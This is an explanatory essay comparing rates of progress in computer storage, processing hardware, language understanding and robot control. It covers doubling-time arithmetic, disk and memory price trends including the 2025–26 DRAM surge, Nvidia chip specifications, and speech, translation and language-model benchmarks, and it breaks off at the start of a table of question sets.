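# Relative rates of progress in computing hardware, language understanding and robot control

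## What is being compared, and why?

Computers have become cheaper and faster and have stored more data since the computer industry began, and forecasters of artificial intelligence have long relied on that record. Progress in language understanding and robot control has been much less regular. Comparing the two kinds of progress means tracking four quantities: how much data a computer can store, how fast it can process data, how well machines understand language, and how well they control robots.

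The comparison matters because of an old disagreement about how soon machines will have general intelligence, meaning the ability to do most of what people can do (definitions differ on whether physical work counts). One side argues that machine intelligence is near because hardware is growing exponentially and will soon match the brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, expected cheap enough hardware in the 2020s. The other side argues that machine intelligence is far away because language understanding and robotics are moving slowly and remain far below human level. Davis (2012) took a similar position on language and vision in *The Singularity and the State of the Art in Artificial Intelligence*. Both sides infer a date from a rate of progress, but the rates are of different kinds, which causes a good deal of confusion.

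### The four quantities

Storage is the amount of data a machine can hold, measured in bytes. One byte is enough for one character of English text. Apple's original Macintosh, from 1984, had roughly 125,000 bytes of working memory, the part a program uses while it runs. The largest supercomputers Moravec cited in 1998 had up to a trillion bytes of it. Disks and other permanent stores hold far more per dollar, and a full account of storage has to cover both kinds.

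Processing is the number of calculations a machine performs per second. The Macintosh executed about half a million instructions per second. Nvidia, the main supplier of AI hardware, released the P100 chip in 2016 and the GB300 more recently. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the GB300 costs about 5.5 times what the P100 cost at launch, after inflation, and delivers roughly 200 times the performance. A dollar therefore buys about 37 times as much performance. This is an increase in price-performance, which is how much computing speed or storage capacity one unit of money buys, after inflation.

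A program needs both memory and speed, and a surplus of one does not make up for a lack of the other. Moravec divided a machine's memory by its speed to get the time it takes to run once through everything in memory. The first Macintosh took a quarter of a second. People thought it very fast, but it could run only small programs. The last model with the same speed had four megabytes and took eight seconds, and Moravec called it intolerably slow. By his account, the ratio had stayed near one second throughout the history of computing because buyers kept asking whether to spend the next dollar on speed or on memory. A forecaster in 1998 could therefore treat memory and speed as a single curve.

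In practice, language understanding in machines now means language models, which are programs that developers train on large amounts of text, and often images, to interpret and produce language. Researchers compare these models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules. One benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, consists of hard questions from many academic fields. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's language model Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% on it with the help of tools. Another measure is the time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%.

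The robot counterpart of a language model is a robot policy, the program that turns a robot's sensor readings and instructions into movements. Many of the tests concern manipulation, which means grasping, moving or assembling objects. *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?* (Yang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) compiles results for tasks that include putting an apple into a drawer in simulation. RT-1, a policy from late 2022, scored 53% on that task. In *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) reviewed robots in the physical world. They found some that pick goods of mixed weight and fragility in working warehouses, but none that could assemble a piece of IKEA furniture. They also stress transfer, a robot's ability to handle objects, places or tasks outside its training. One robot in their review could turn a key in a lock, but its makers had not shown it doing so with unfamiliar locks.

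### Resources and abilities

Storage and processing are resources that a laboratory can buy and add together. Two identical disks, for example, hold twice as much as one. Language understanding and robot control are abilities that researchers have to infer from performance on tasks somebody chose, and they do not add up in this way. Combining two language models that each answer 40% of an exam correctly does not necessarily produce a system that answers 80%, since both may get the same easy questions right.

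Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a set of regularly updated charts, uses different units for growth in computing and growth in model capability. It reports chip performance per dollar and training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model, as multiples per year with doubling times. It reports model capability as a gain of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's own index, without a doubling time. A doubling time would not be meaningful because the index has no natural zero, so a model with twice the points is not twice as capable, just as a day at 20°C is not twice as warm as a day at 10°C.

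The growth rate of a computing resource can be used to predict when a given number of calculations per second will be available at a given price. Predicting when machines will gain an ability also requires a premise about what the resource will make possible, and that premise has to come from experience with the ability itself. Moravec drew one from thirty years of computer vision. Programs could track a white line at a million instructions per second, follow complex patches of grey at ten million, and follow a road at a hundred million. A thousand million would be enough for a coarse sense of three-dimensional space. Each further skill took about ten times the speed. If that pattern holds, exponential growth in hardware brings new skills at even intervals, not at an accelerating pace. But the pattern comes from a single field, and Moravec acknowledged that the data faded out at the next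 tenfold increase in speed.

Algorithmic progress is another input besides hardware. It is improvement in methods that lets a model reach the same performance with less processing, or "compute". *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats this progress as equivalent to adding hardware, because a fixed set of chips running better methods does the work of a larger set running the old ones. The gains from better chips, higher spending and better methods can then be multiplied into one measure, "effective compute", which the paper estimates grows about tenfold a year. Effective compute is a resource, so the estimate doesn't imply that models become ten times as capable each year.

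### Growth factors and doubling times

Suppose a quantity starts at Q and grows by a factor g each year. After t years it stands at Q × g^t. It has doubled when g^t = 2, and taking natural logarithms of both sides gives t × ln g = ln 2. The doubling time, which is how long a quantity takes to double if it keeps growing at its measured rate, is therefore:

doubling time in years = ln 2 / ln g

Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown by 49% a year since 2023 (g = 1.49), which gives a doubling time of ln 2 / ln 1.49, or 1.7 years. The training compute of frontier language models, the most capable of their day, has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (g = 5), which gives a doubling time of ln 2 / ln 5, or 5.2 months. Over five years, these rates would multiply chip performance per dollar by about 7 and training compute by 3,125.

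Training compute can outrun price-performance because developers also spend more, and growth factors multiply. Training costs rise about 3.5 times a year by Epoch AI's estimate, while each dollar buys 1.49 times as much performance. The product, 5.2, is close to the factor of 5 for training compute itself. (The periods do not match exactly, so the agreement is only rough.)

A doubling time depends on which stretch of the past it summarises. From 2023 to mid-2024, the price-performance of AI chips grew by only 6% a year in Epoch AI's data, a doubling time of twelve years. Then buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips, and growth jumped to roughly a doubling every year. The 49% is an average across both periods. Its 90% interval runs from 36% to 66% a year, which compounds over a decade to a factor of 22 at the low end and 159 at the high end.

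### Straight lines and ceilings

On an ordinary chart, exponential growth looks almost flat at first and then rises steeply, so it is hard to tell a steady growth rate from an accelerating one. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal multiples, so 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are evenly spaced. If a quantity starts at Q and is multiplied by g each year, its logarithm after t years is log Q + t × log g, which plots as a straight line with slope log g. In base-10 logarithms, the slope is 0.7 per year for training compute and 0.17 for chip price-performance.

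Moravec used such a chart to show how much computing power $1,000 had bought since 1900. The amount rose a thousandfold between 1900 and 1940, or about ten doublings, and a millionfold between 1940 and 1980, or about twenty. The doubling time therefore fell from about four years to about two. The line on the chart bends upwards because growth was faster than exponential.

Benchmark scores cannot grow like this for long, because most are capped at 100%. Claude Fable 5.2's score of 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, for example, cannot double. A score that began at 10% would reach the cap in under six years if it grew 1.49-fold a year, and in about seventeen months if it grew fivefold a year. Real scores flatten as they near the top, and they would do so even if the underlying ability kept improving at the same rate. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best systems score so high that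 it no longer separates them. New and difficult tests have the opposite problem. Yang and colleagues point out that most robot policies score in single digits on such tests, so there is again little to tell them apart.

Measuring success in odds instead of percentages avoids the ceiling, because odds have no upper limit and can keep doubling. A policy that succeeds 90% of the time has odds of 9 to 1, or nine successes for each failure. Doubling those odds to 18 to 1 raises its success rate to about 95%. The same doubling takes a policy from 50% to 67%, or from 10% to 18%. Yang and colleagues call one policy twice as capable as another when its odds of success are twice as high. They report their results on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of success of 10 to 1. Each doubling of the odds adds 400 × log₁₀ 2, or about 120 points, anywhere on the scale.

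The apparent rate of progress in chess depends on the choice of unit, a problem that doesn't arise with bytes or calculations per second. In a January 2018 post on the blog of Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, Ed Felten discussed a chart of chess programs' Elo ratings since the 1980s. The ratings rose almost linearly for more than thirty years while the computing capacity behind them grew exponentially, and Felten concluded that exponential inputs had produced only linear gains. But Elo points are logarithms of odds, so a straight line in Elo means that the odds of beating a fixed opponent grew exponentially. The same thirty years can therefore be described as a steady doubling of those odds.

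## How fast have data storage and processing improved?

The rate of improvement in storage and processing depends on the measure. Disks can be compared by density, price and reading speed, and chips by transistor count, clock speed, power draw and price. Some of these have grown by more than 60% a year, while others have hardly changed. Disk density and clock speed both grew fastest before about 2005, but AI chips have kept improving at close to the fastest pace of that era.

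### Disks, flash and tape

The hard disk has the longest record, going back to 1956. It stores each bit as a magnetised patch on a spinning platter, and its density is the number of bits per square inch of surface. The Register (2014), quoting a 2005 *Scientific American* article, reports that density rose 50-million-fold, from 2,000 to 100 billion bits per square inch. The Register gives the span as 41 years, but 1956 to 2005 is 49 years, so density grew by an average of 44% a year and doubled about every 1.9 years. The *Scientific American* article called the trend Kryder's law, after Mark Kryder, then chief technology officer of the disk maker Seagate, and predicted that density would continue to more than double every two years.

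Prices fell even faster. According to HumanProgress, a website that collects long-run data, a gigabyte of disk storage cost $300,000 around 1980, or nearly $1 million in 2018 dollars. In late 2018 an eight-terabyte drive sold for $199.27, about 2.5 cents a gigabyte. Capacity per dollar grew by close to 60% a year, doubling every year and a half. Manufacturers fitted more bits into each square inch and also made each square inch more cheaply.

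Disk makers raised density by shrinking the magnetised patches that store data, which required more sensitive read heads and films with finer magnetic grains. Each patch has to contain many grains, because a single grain gives too noisy a signal. Smaller patches therefore need smaller grains, which are less stable. The energy that keeps a grain magnetised in one direction is proportional to its volume and to the material's stiffness, or resistance to a change of magnetic direction. For data to last ten years, that energy has to be roughly 60 times the typical energy of heat at the disk's temperature. If a grain's volume falls to a quarter, the stiffness must rise fourfold. But writing on a stiffer material takes a stronger field, and by about 2010 write heads were close to the strongest field they could produce.

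One way round the limit is to heat each spot with a laser during writing, which makes the material briefly easier to magnetise. Seagate did not ship such drives in volume until 2024, and in the meantime growth in disk density slowed sharply. *Moore's Law Scaling Realities for Storage Components*, by Fontana, Decad and Biskeborn, compared storage media with a density that doubles every two years, or grows 41% a year. If a square inch always costs the same to make, that growth cuts the cost of a bit by 29% a year. Over eight years up to the mid-2010s, disk density grew by only 14% a year, and its growth was still slowing. The density of magnetic tape grew by 25% a year. Flash, the memory chip in phones and solid-state drives, grew by 33% a year with no sign of slowing. Flash makers could also increase density by stacking cells in layers and storing several bits in each.

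Disk makers also put more platters into each drive and filled the drives with helium, which drags on the platters less than air. Extra platters add cost as well as capacity, which limits how much they lower the price per gigabyte. Backblaze, a backup company that buys disks in bulk, paid an average of $0.114 per gigabyte in 2009 and $0.014 in November 2022. Capacity per dollar therefore grew eightfold, or about 16% a year before adjusting for inflation, doubling every 4.6 years. Growth slowed from about 35% a year between January 2009 and January 2011 to about 16% a year between January 2015 and January 2017.

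Working memory has followed neither of these trends. Moravec observed that memory divided by speed had stayed near one second, which implies that memory per dollar grew about as fast as speed per dollar up to 1998. The two rates have since diverged, at least on the chips that run AI.

### Capacity and the speed of moving data

A disk's capacity depends on how closely bits are packed along each track and how close the tracks are to each other. Only the spacing along the track affects reading speed, because the head follows one track at a time. If engineers halve the spacing in both directions, capacity quadruples but reading speed only doubles. Spinning the platter faster would also speed up reading, but most disks have turned at 7,200 revolutions a minute or less since the 1990s. A one-terabyte disk from 2009, reading about 100 megabytes a second, took under three hours to read in full. A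 20-terabyte disk reading 250 megabytes a second takes about 22 hours.

In AI chips the equivalent problem is bandwidth, the rate at which data travels between the memory and the processor beside it. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) compiles specifications for 102 of Nvidia's datacentre chips released between 2007 and 2025. (GPU stands for graphics processing unit, which is what these chips originally were.) Memory size grew by 23.4% a year and bandwidth by 22.6%, so at first sight the two have kept pace.

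Memory bandwidth kept pace with capacity because of one change in technology. In 2016 Nvidia began using high-bandwidth memory, which stacks memory chips next to the processor and connects them to it with a very wide link. Bandwidth jumped to 732 gigabytes a second, from 333 in the best chip of the previous generation, while capacity fell from 32 gigabytes to 16. Within each technology, capacity grew faster than bandwidth, at 32% a year against 27% for high-bandwidth memory and 18% against 13% for the older kind. Without another such jump, bandwidth should start to fall behind capacity again.

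Memory bandwidth has fallen far behind arithmetic speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the number of 16-bit calculations a chip can do for each byte it can fetch grew by 32.5% a year, which compounds to a factor of nearly 160 over 18 years. A program that uses each number many times after fetching it can exploit the extra speed, but one that uses each number only once leaves most of the processor idle. Engineers call this problem the memory wall.

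### Memory prices in 2025 and 2026

Most long-run price series end before late 2025, when memory prices began to climb steeply. Our World in Data's *Historical price of disk drives* (2024) covers 1956 to 2023, and its *Historical price of memory* (2024) covers 1957 to 2023. The type of memory that matters most here is DRAM, the working memory of nearly all computers. Large buyers of DRAM renegotiate their contract prices every quarter, and the market research firm TrendForce surveys those prices.

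At the end of October 2025, TrendForce (2025) raised its forecast for the fourth-quarter increase in conventional DRAM prices from 8–13% to 18–23%. Prices actually rose 45–50% (Evertiq, 2026). They then rose 93–98% in the first quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Rapid Contract Price Surge Drives 1Q26 DRAM Industry Up 81% QoQ* (2026), which forecast a further 58–63% for the second quarter. Revenue for that quarter fits the forecast. TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Revenue Rises 59.5% QoQ in 2Q26* puts industry sales at nearly $155 billion, with only modest growth in the number of bits shipped, so most of the increase came from higher prices.

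Price increases then slowed, though by how much is less certain. Li (2026), in *Memory prices defy cooling hopes as AI demand drives fresh 3Q26 hikes*, reported that suppliers were signalling third-quarter increases of around 30%, while TrendForce's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026) forecast 13–18%. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) gives TrendForce's fourth-quarter forecast as 10–15%. If the measured increases are compounded with TrendForce's forecasts, conventional DRAM would cost between 5.5 and 6.6 times as much at the end of 2026 as it did in the third quarter of 2025.

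Flash prices followed a quarter later. TrendForce's *1Q26 Memory Price Outlook Sharply Upgraded as QoQ Increases Hit Record Highs* (2026) forecast that flash contract prices would rise 55–60% in the first quarter, and Tom's Hardware's *DRAM prices predicted to jump 63% in Q2, NAND up to 75%* gives a forecast of 70–75% for the second. Together with forecasts of 10–15% and 15–20% for the remaining two quarters, these imply that flash will end 2026 at 3.3 to 3.9 times its price at the end of 2025.

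The cause is demand from AI data centres, which need memory both in the machines that hold AI chips and in the ordinary servers that run AI agents' software. New factory space takes years to build, so manufacturers have moved existing capacity from consumer products to server memory. According to Evertiq, PC makers have responded by fitting smaller solid-state drives in mainstream models. A typical laptop buyer in 2026 is therefore getting less storage for the money than a year earlier.

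TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that DRAM and flash memory account for 47% of large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and will account for 68% in 2027, while total spending rises by half. On those figures, spending on everything else, from processors to buildings, would fall by about 9% in 2027. That would be odd during a data-centre building boom, which suggests that the 68% estimate is somewhat high.

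If capacity per dollar normally doubles every two years, a sixfold price rise undoes about five years of progress. The chips did not get worse, but price-performance depends on the market as well as the engineering, and in 2026 the market affected it far more. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports forecasts of smaller price increases in the first half of 2027 and increases of 0–5% in each of the last two quarters, with no quarter in which prices fall.

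### Transistor counts and clock speed

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised his forecast to a doubling every two years. The popular version of Moore's law has computing power doubling every 18 months. Over a decade, that gives a factor of about 100, compared with 32 for two-year doublings.

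Transistor counts have kept to Moore's revised rate. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had 2,300 transistors. Nvidia's B200, released in 2024, has 208 billion on two pieces of silicon that work as one chip. The count therefore grew by 41% a year, doubling every two years. Some of that growth came from making chips larger. The 4004 covered 12 square millimetres, and the B200 covers roughly 1,600. The number of transistors per square millimetre doubled about every 2.7 years.

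For a long time smaller transistors were also faster. The clock of a processor sets how many steps it takes each second. Apple's 1984 Macintosh ran at about 8 million steps a second, and Intel's fastest desktop chip at the end of 2004 ran at 3.8 billion, nearly 500 times as many. Twenty years later the fastest desktop chips reached about 6.2 billion, a gain of only 63%. (A processor can also do more work at each step, and designers kept improving on that, so total speed did not stall as badly as the clock.)

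The reason for the stall is heat. The power a transistor uses in switching is proportional to C × V² × f, where C is its capacitance (roughly, how much charge it must move for each volt), V is the voltage and f is the clock speed. Suppose a new generation of chips shrinks every length by a factor of 1.4. Each transistor then takes up half the area, and C falls by a factor of 1.4. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM showed that engineers could cut V by the same factor and raise f by 1.4. Power per transistor then changes by

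(1/1.4) × (1/1.4)² × 1.4 = 1/1.4² ≈ 1/2.

When a transistor uses half the power and takes up half the area, the heat from each square millimetre stays the same. A manufacturer could therefore double the number of transistors and run them 40% faster without making the chip hotter.

In the mid-2000s the voltage stopped falling. A transistor is a switch that turns on above a threshold voltage, and lowering the supply voltage without losing speed means lowering the threshold too. But a switch with a low threshold never quite turns off. At room temperature the leakage current grows tenfold for every 60 millivolts or so taken off the threshold, and in practice it grows faster. With the voltage fixed, the same shrink leaves the power used by each transistor unchanged, since (1/1.4) × 1 × 1.4 = 1. Each transistor takes up half the area, so heat per square millimetre doubles with every generation.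 Holding the clock speed steady reduces the increase to 40%, which is still too much if it continues for long. Intel cancelled its planned four-gigahertz Pentium 4 in 2004 and began selling chips with two processors the following year.

### Parallel chips

Manufacturers still had more transistors in each generation, and they used them to add processors instead of making faster ones. Extra processors help only with work that can be split into independent parts. Drawing a picture on a screen is one example, because the chip can compute most pixels independently, and graphics chips had been designed to do this from the start. Training a neural network turned out to be another, because it mostly consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, and each entry in the result is a separate sum.

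Nvidia then adapted its chips to this work. In 2016 it added circuits for 16-bit arithmetic, which is less precise than the usual 32-bit kind but runs faster and uses half the memory. In 2017 it added tensor cores, units that multiply two small tables of numbers and add a third to the result in one operation. Each of the first tensor cores did 64 multiplications and 64 additions per clock cycle, while an ordinary core did one of each.

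Del Sozzo and colleagues fitted an exponential curve to each specification. Peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic grew by 62.3% a year across all 102 chips, doubling every 1.43 years. For the fastest chip of each year, it grew by 68.7% a year, slightly less than the growth in Intel's desktop processors in the late 1990s, when smaller transistors still allowed faster clock speeds. Parallel chips therefore restored something close to the old pace for the kinds of work that suit them.

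Nvidia's faster chips also used more power and cost more. Under Dennard's rules, a faster chip needed no more power per square millimetre, but the rated power of Nvidia's top chip rose from 171 watts in 2007 to 1,100 watts in 2025, or 8.6% a year. Its launch price rose by 22.7% a year. Across the whole range, power rose by 4.6% a year and price by 14.8%. The price figures are uncertain because Nvidia seldom publishes list prices for these chips, and the study found none for about a third of them.

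Energy efficiency has improved quickly because chips' speed grew much faster than their power use. Among each year's top chips, 16-bit calculations per watt grew by 55.4% a year, doubling in under 19 months. This measure uses rated power, which is typically only about two-thirds of the most a chip can draw, so it is more reliable for tracking the trend than for estimating electricity costs. Efficiency improved faster than price-performance, so the purchase price has become a larger part of the cost of a calculation.

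### Numerical precision

A calculation can keep many digits of a number or only a few. In the standard formats, a 64-bit number carries about 16 significant decimal digits, a 32-bit number about seven and a 16-bit number about three. Scientific simulations often need the longer formats, while neural networks work with surprisingly short ones. Circuits for shorter numbers are smaller, so more of them fit on a chip, and halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed.

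The measured rate of progress depends heavily on the number format, so a climate modeller and an AI developer who bought the same chips would have seen very different rates of improvement. For the same set of Nvidia chips, Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate annual gains of 62% at 16 bits and 51% at 32 bits. At 64 bits, they estimate 40% for the chips that have many 64-bit units and 20% for the rest. Nvidia's top chips have become slower at 64-bit calculations since a peak in 2022.

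Nvidia's own figure, known as Huang's law after its chief executive Jensen Huang, is much higher than any of these. According to the version presented in 2024, AI computing grew a thousandfold in eight years, or 138% a year. That version compares a 2016 chip doing 19 trillion 16-bit calculations a second with a 2024 chip doing 20,000 trillion 4-bit calculations a second, on data arranged so that the chip can skip half the numbers because they are zero. The shorter format accounts for a factor of four and the skipped zeros for a factor of two. Without them, the gain is about 130-fold, or 84% a year. This is still very fast, but it covers a single product line between two well-chosen dates.

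It is also a poor basis for a forecast. A designer can halve a 4-bit format only twice more before reaching a single bit, and accuracy suffers as the format shrinks. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that even their own lower rates will continue, because manufacturers cannot keep repeating the gains from shorter formats and multi-piece chips. That seems right in principle, though engineers have found a new gain of this sort every few years since 2016.

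### Performance per dollar

Epoch AI's estimate of 49% a year partly avoids the problem of precision by multiplying each chip's peak number of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that doubles its speed by halving the number of bits therefore scores no higher. But Nvidia's B300 does about three times as many operations at 4 bits as at 8, so it still scores over 50% higher at 4 bits than at 8.

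The estimate covers what customers bought, which is different from the best chip on offer. For each quarter, Epoch AI takes 24 types of AI chip and computes

performance per dollar = Σ (performance × units sold) / Σ (price × units sold).

A chip that accounts for half of that quarter's spending therefore has half the weight in the average. The 49% is the slope of an exponential curve fitted to the 12 quarters from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. Prices are in constant 2025 dollars; without the inflation adjustment, the figure would be 45%.

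Such an average can stay flat while chips improve, then jump when buyers switch to newer ones. In early 2024, Nvidia's H100 and the closely related H200 accounted for about 72% of spending, and the price of an H100 had fallen only from $30,000 to $28,000, so the series is nearly flat until mid-2024. By the last quarter of 2025, two newer chips with 1.8 and 2.3 times the H100's performance per dollar accounted for 79% of spending. Average performance per dollar was 91% higher for chips bought in 2025 than for those bought in 2024, compared with a 23% increase from 2023 to 2024.

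The estimated rate depends on the method used, because the data cover few quarters and include one big jump. Performance per dollar rose from about 560 billion bit-operations per second to about 1,400 billion in eleven quarters, a factor of 2.5, or 40% a year from start to end. The fitted curve is steeper because the series was flat at first, rose quickly in late 2024 and 2025, and then levelled off in the final quarter. Both rates lie within Epoch AI's interval of 36% to 66%. A longer comparison supports the higher rate, since the 37-fold gain between Nvidia's chips of 2016 and 2025 also works out at about 49% a year.

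The chip prices are not directly comparable. Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own use, so Epoch AI counts what they pay their manufacturers, while Nvidia's prices include its large profit margin. This is partly why Google's chip looks 2.5 times as good value as Nvidia's best. Google's chip made up under 3% of the spending in the last quarter, so it distorts the average only slightly.

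Older estimates were lower. Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025) says speed per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, or grows 32% a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite similar results from others and attribute the difference to the choice of hardware. Some of those studies mix datacentre chips with gaming cards or leave out tensor cores. Their own figure for 16-bit arithmetic on Nvidia's datacentre chips is 40.8% a year before inflation, close to Epoch AI's 45% on the same basis. A rate between 40% and 50% is the better estimate of how quickly AI developers get more speed for their money. Memory per dollar grew only 9% a year, and bandwidth per dollar grew 8%.

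All these figures use peak speeds from manufacturers' data sheets, but useful work can grow faster or slower than peak speed. For example, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the raw 8-bit computing power behind it grew 2.6-fold.

The 49% figure also predates the rise in memory prices. Epoch AI still gave it as the current rate in November 2026, but the sales data end in December 2025. The contract price of high-bandwidth memory fell in early 2026, while the price of ordinary memory was soaring, and then began to rise. EconoTimes reports expected prices of $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027 for the next version of high-bandwidth memory. At those prices, the 270 gigabytes in a B300 would cost between $6,500 and $11,900, compared with $26,000 for an entire H100 in 2025. Unless Nvidia accepts a smaller margin, higher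 memory prices will offset part of the next gain in performance per dollar.

### Rates of improvement in storage and processing

The table gives growth per year, with doubling times in years unless it says otherwise. Prices are before inflation except where it says "real".

| Quantity and unit | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disk density, bits per square inch | 1956–2005 | 44% | 1.9 | The Register |
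| Disk density, bits per square inch | Eight years to the mid-2010s | 14% | 5.3 | Fontana and colleagues |
| Flash density, bits per unit area | Same | 33% | 2.4 | Fontana and colleagues |
| Tape density, bits per unit area | Same | 25% | 3.1 | Fontana and colleagues |
| Disk capacity, gigabytes per real dollar | About 1980–2018 | About 60% | 1.5 | HumanProgress |
| Disk capacity, gigabytes per dollar | 2009–2022 | 16% | 4.6 | Backblaze |
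| Conventional DRAM, bits per dollar | Q3 2025–Q4 2026, part forecast | −74% to −78% | Halves in about 6 months | TrendForce |
| Flash, bits per dollar | Q4 2025–Q4 2026, forecast | −70% to −74% | Halves in 6–7 months | TrendForce |
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2024 | 41% | 2.0 | Intel 4004 to Nvidia B200 |
| Desktop clock speed, steps per second | 1984–2004 | 36% | 2.2 | Fastest Intel chip against the Macintosh |
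| Desktop clock speed, steps per second | 2004–2024 | 2.5% | 28 | Fastest desktop chips |
| Nvidia chips, 16-bit operations per second | 2007–2025 | 62% | 1.4 | Del Sozzo and colleagues |
| Nvidia chips, 32-bit operations per second | 2007–2025 | 51% | 1.7 | Del Sozzo and colleagues |
| Nvidia chips, 64-bit operations per second | 2008–2025 | 20–40% | 2.1–3.8 | Del Sozzo and colleagues |
| Nvidia chips, memory size in gigabytes | 2007–2025 | 23% | 3.3 | Del Sozzo and colleagues |
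| Nvidia chips, bandwidth in gigabytes per second | 2007–2025 | 23% | 3.4 | Del Sozzo and colleagues |
| Nvidia chips, rated power in watts | 2007–2025 | 4.6% | 15 | Del Sozzo and colleagues |
| Nvidia chips, launch price in dollars | 2007–2025 | 15% | 5.0 | Del Sozzo and colleagues |
| Nvidia's top chips, 16-bit operations per second per watt | 2007–2025 | 55% | 1.6 | Del Sozzo and colleagues |
| Nvidia chips, 16-bit operations per second per dollar | 2007–2025 | 41% | 2.0 | Del Sozzo and colleagues |
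| AI chips sold, bit-operations per second per real dollar | 2023–2025 | 49% | 1.7 | Epoch AI |

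## How is progress in language understanding measured, and how fast has it been?

Disk capacity from 1956 to 2026 can be plotted on one chart because a bit is a fixed unit, but language understanding has no such unit. Researchers have counted errors in transcripts, compared machine translations with human ones, scored models on predicting the next word, and given them exams. They changed tests each time machines scored too well for a test to show further progress, or when it turned out to measure a narrower ability than it seemed to. The record is therefore a series of short curves in different units.

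### Speech recognition

The oldest measure still in use is the word error rate. A person and a machine transcribe the same recording, and a scoring program finds the smallest number of changes that turns the machine's version into the person's. If the machine replaced S words, dropped D words and added I words, and the person's transcript has N words, then:

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

Added words count as errors, so a very bad system can score above 100%.

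Much of the record comes from Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations between strangers that Texas Instruments recorded in the early 1990s. IBM's system had an error rate of 43% on such calls in 1995 and 15% in 2004, so errors halved about every six years. Then progress almost stopped. In 2010 the writer Robert Fortner in effect declared the field dead, and in 2012 Davis gave a gloomy account of language processing.

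By then the plateau was already ending. In 2011 Frank Seide and colleagues at Microsoft replaced one statistical component of a fairly simple recogniser with a deep neural network, and its error rate fell from 23.6% to 16.1%. That was roughly level with IBM's elaborate system of 2004, though the comparison is loose because the test conversations differed. The new method kept improving, and errors halved about every three and a half years. This was the fastest stretch in the whole series, and extrapolating from the 2004 to 2010 results would have missed it. In 2017 Microsoft reached 5.1%, the same error rate that IBM measured for professional transcribers that year.

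Word error rate measures only the accuracy of transcription. If a doctor says "the patient does not have a fever" and the machine writes "now" instead of "not", one word in seven is wrong, so the error rate is 14%, but the meaning is reversed. Dropping "the" would give the same error rate without changing the meaning. A score also applies to only one kind of recording. Microsoft's 2016 system had an error rate of 5.8% on Switchboard and 11% on calls between friends and relatives, who talk less carefully.

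### Translation

Kishore Papineni and colleagues at IBM introduced the standard automatic score for translation, BLEU, in 2002. A program takes every run of one, two, three and four words in the machine's translation and checks what fraction of them also occurs in a translation by a person. If the four fractions are p₁ to p₄, then:

BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

B is a penalty for translations shorter than the human one. Researchers usually multiply the result by 100. On a standard set of English news articles translated into German, the best system of 2014 scored 20.7. Google's transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, scored 28.4 in 2017, and a system from Facebook and Google researchers reached about 35 the following year.

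BLEU measures how closely a machine's wording matches a human translation, so a score of 35 does not mean that 35% of the sentences are right. Suppose the machine writes "He quit smoking last year" and the human translator wrote "He gave up smoking last year". Four of the machine's five words match, as do two of its four pairs and one of its three triples, but neither of its four-word sequences matches. Because BLEU multiplies these four fractions together, this good translation scores zero. Averaging over thousands of sentences makes the problem harder to see but doesn't fix it. BLEU ranks similar systems well, but it is a poor measure of how close any of them is to a competent human.

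Human judges can rate translations instead, but their verdict depends on how much of the text they see. In 2018 Microsoft announced that its Chinese-to-English system matched professional translators on news, after judges had rated sentences one at a time. When Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk showed judges whole articles, the judges preferred the human translations. A pronoun can look fine in its own sentence but refer to the wrong person in the context of the article.

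### Predicting the next word

Prediction error can be calculated without human judges. A language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next in a text. If it gave the actual next word a probability of 1 in 8, its error on that word is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. The average over a long text is the model's error in bits per word, and raising 2 to that power gives its perplexity. A perplexity of 8 means the model's average error is the same as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words each time.

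On the Penn Treebank, a collection of *Wall Street Journal* articles, a good method based on counting short word sequences had a perplexity of 141. A neural network reached 78 in 2014. OpenAI's GPT-2 reached 36 in 2019 and GPT-3 reached 20.5 in 2020, although OpenAI had trained neither model specially for this collection. In bits per word, the four results are 7.1, 6.3, 5.2 and 4.4. Overall, perplexity fell about sevenfold while bits per word fell 39%, so the apparent size of the advance depends on the unit, as it does with chess ratings.

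Prediction error cannot reach zero, because people's writing is not fully predictable. In 1951 the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated from guessing games that English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits of information per letter. Nobody knows the lowest possible error precisely, so nobody can say what share of the avoidable error remains.

A bigger drawback is that the average gives little weight to the words that matter most. In a thousand-word text containing one multiplication, a model that learns to multiply may raise its probability for the answer from 1 in 1,000 to near certainty. This saves about 10 bits but lowers the average error by only 0.01 bits per word, which is easy to overlook. Further training to follow instructions and solve problems can also make models much more useful but worse at predicting ordinary text. After about 2020, most comparisons between models relied on questions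 with known answers.

### Question sets and their replacements

The table shows five prominent question sets. The last column gives human scores on the same questions where somebody has measured or estimated them.

| Question set | Released | Early score | Later score | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
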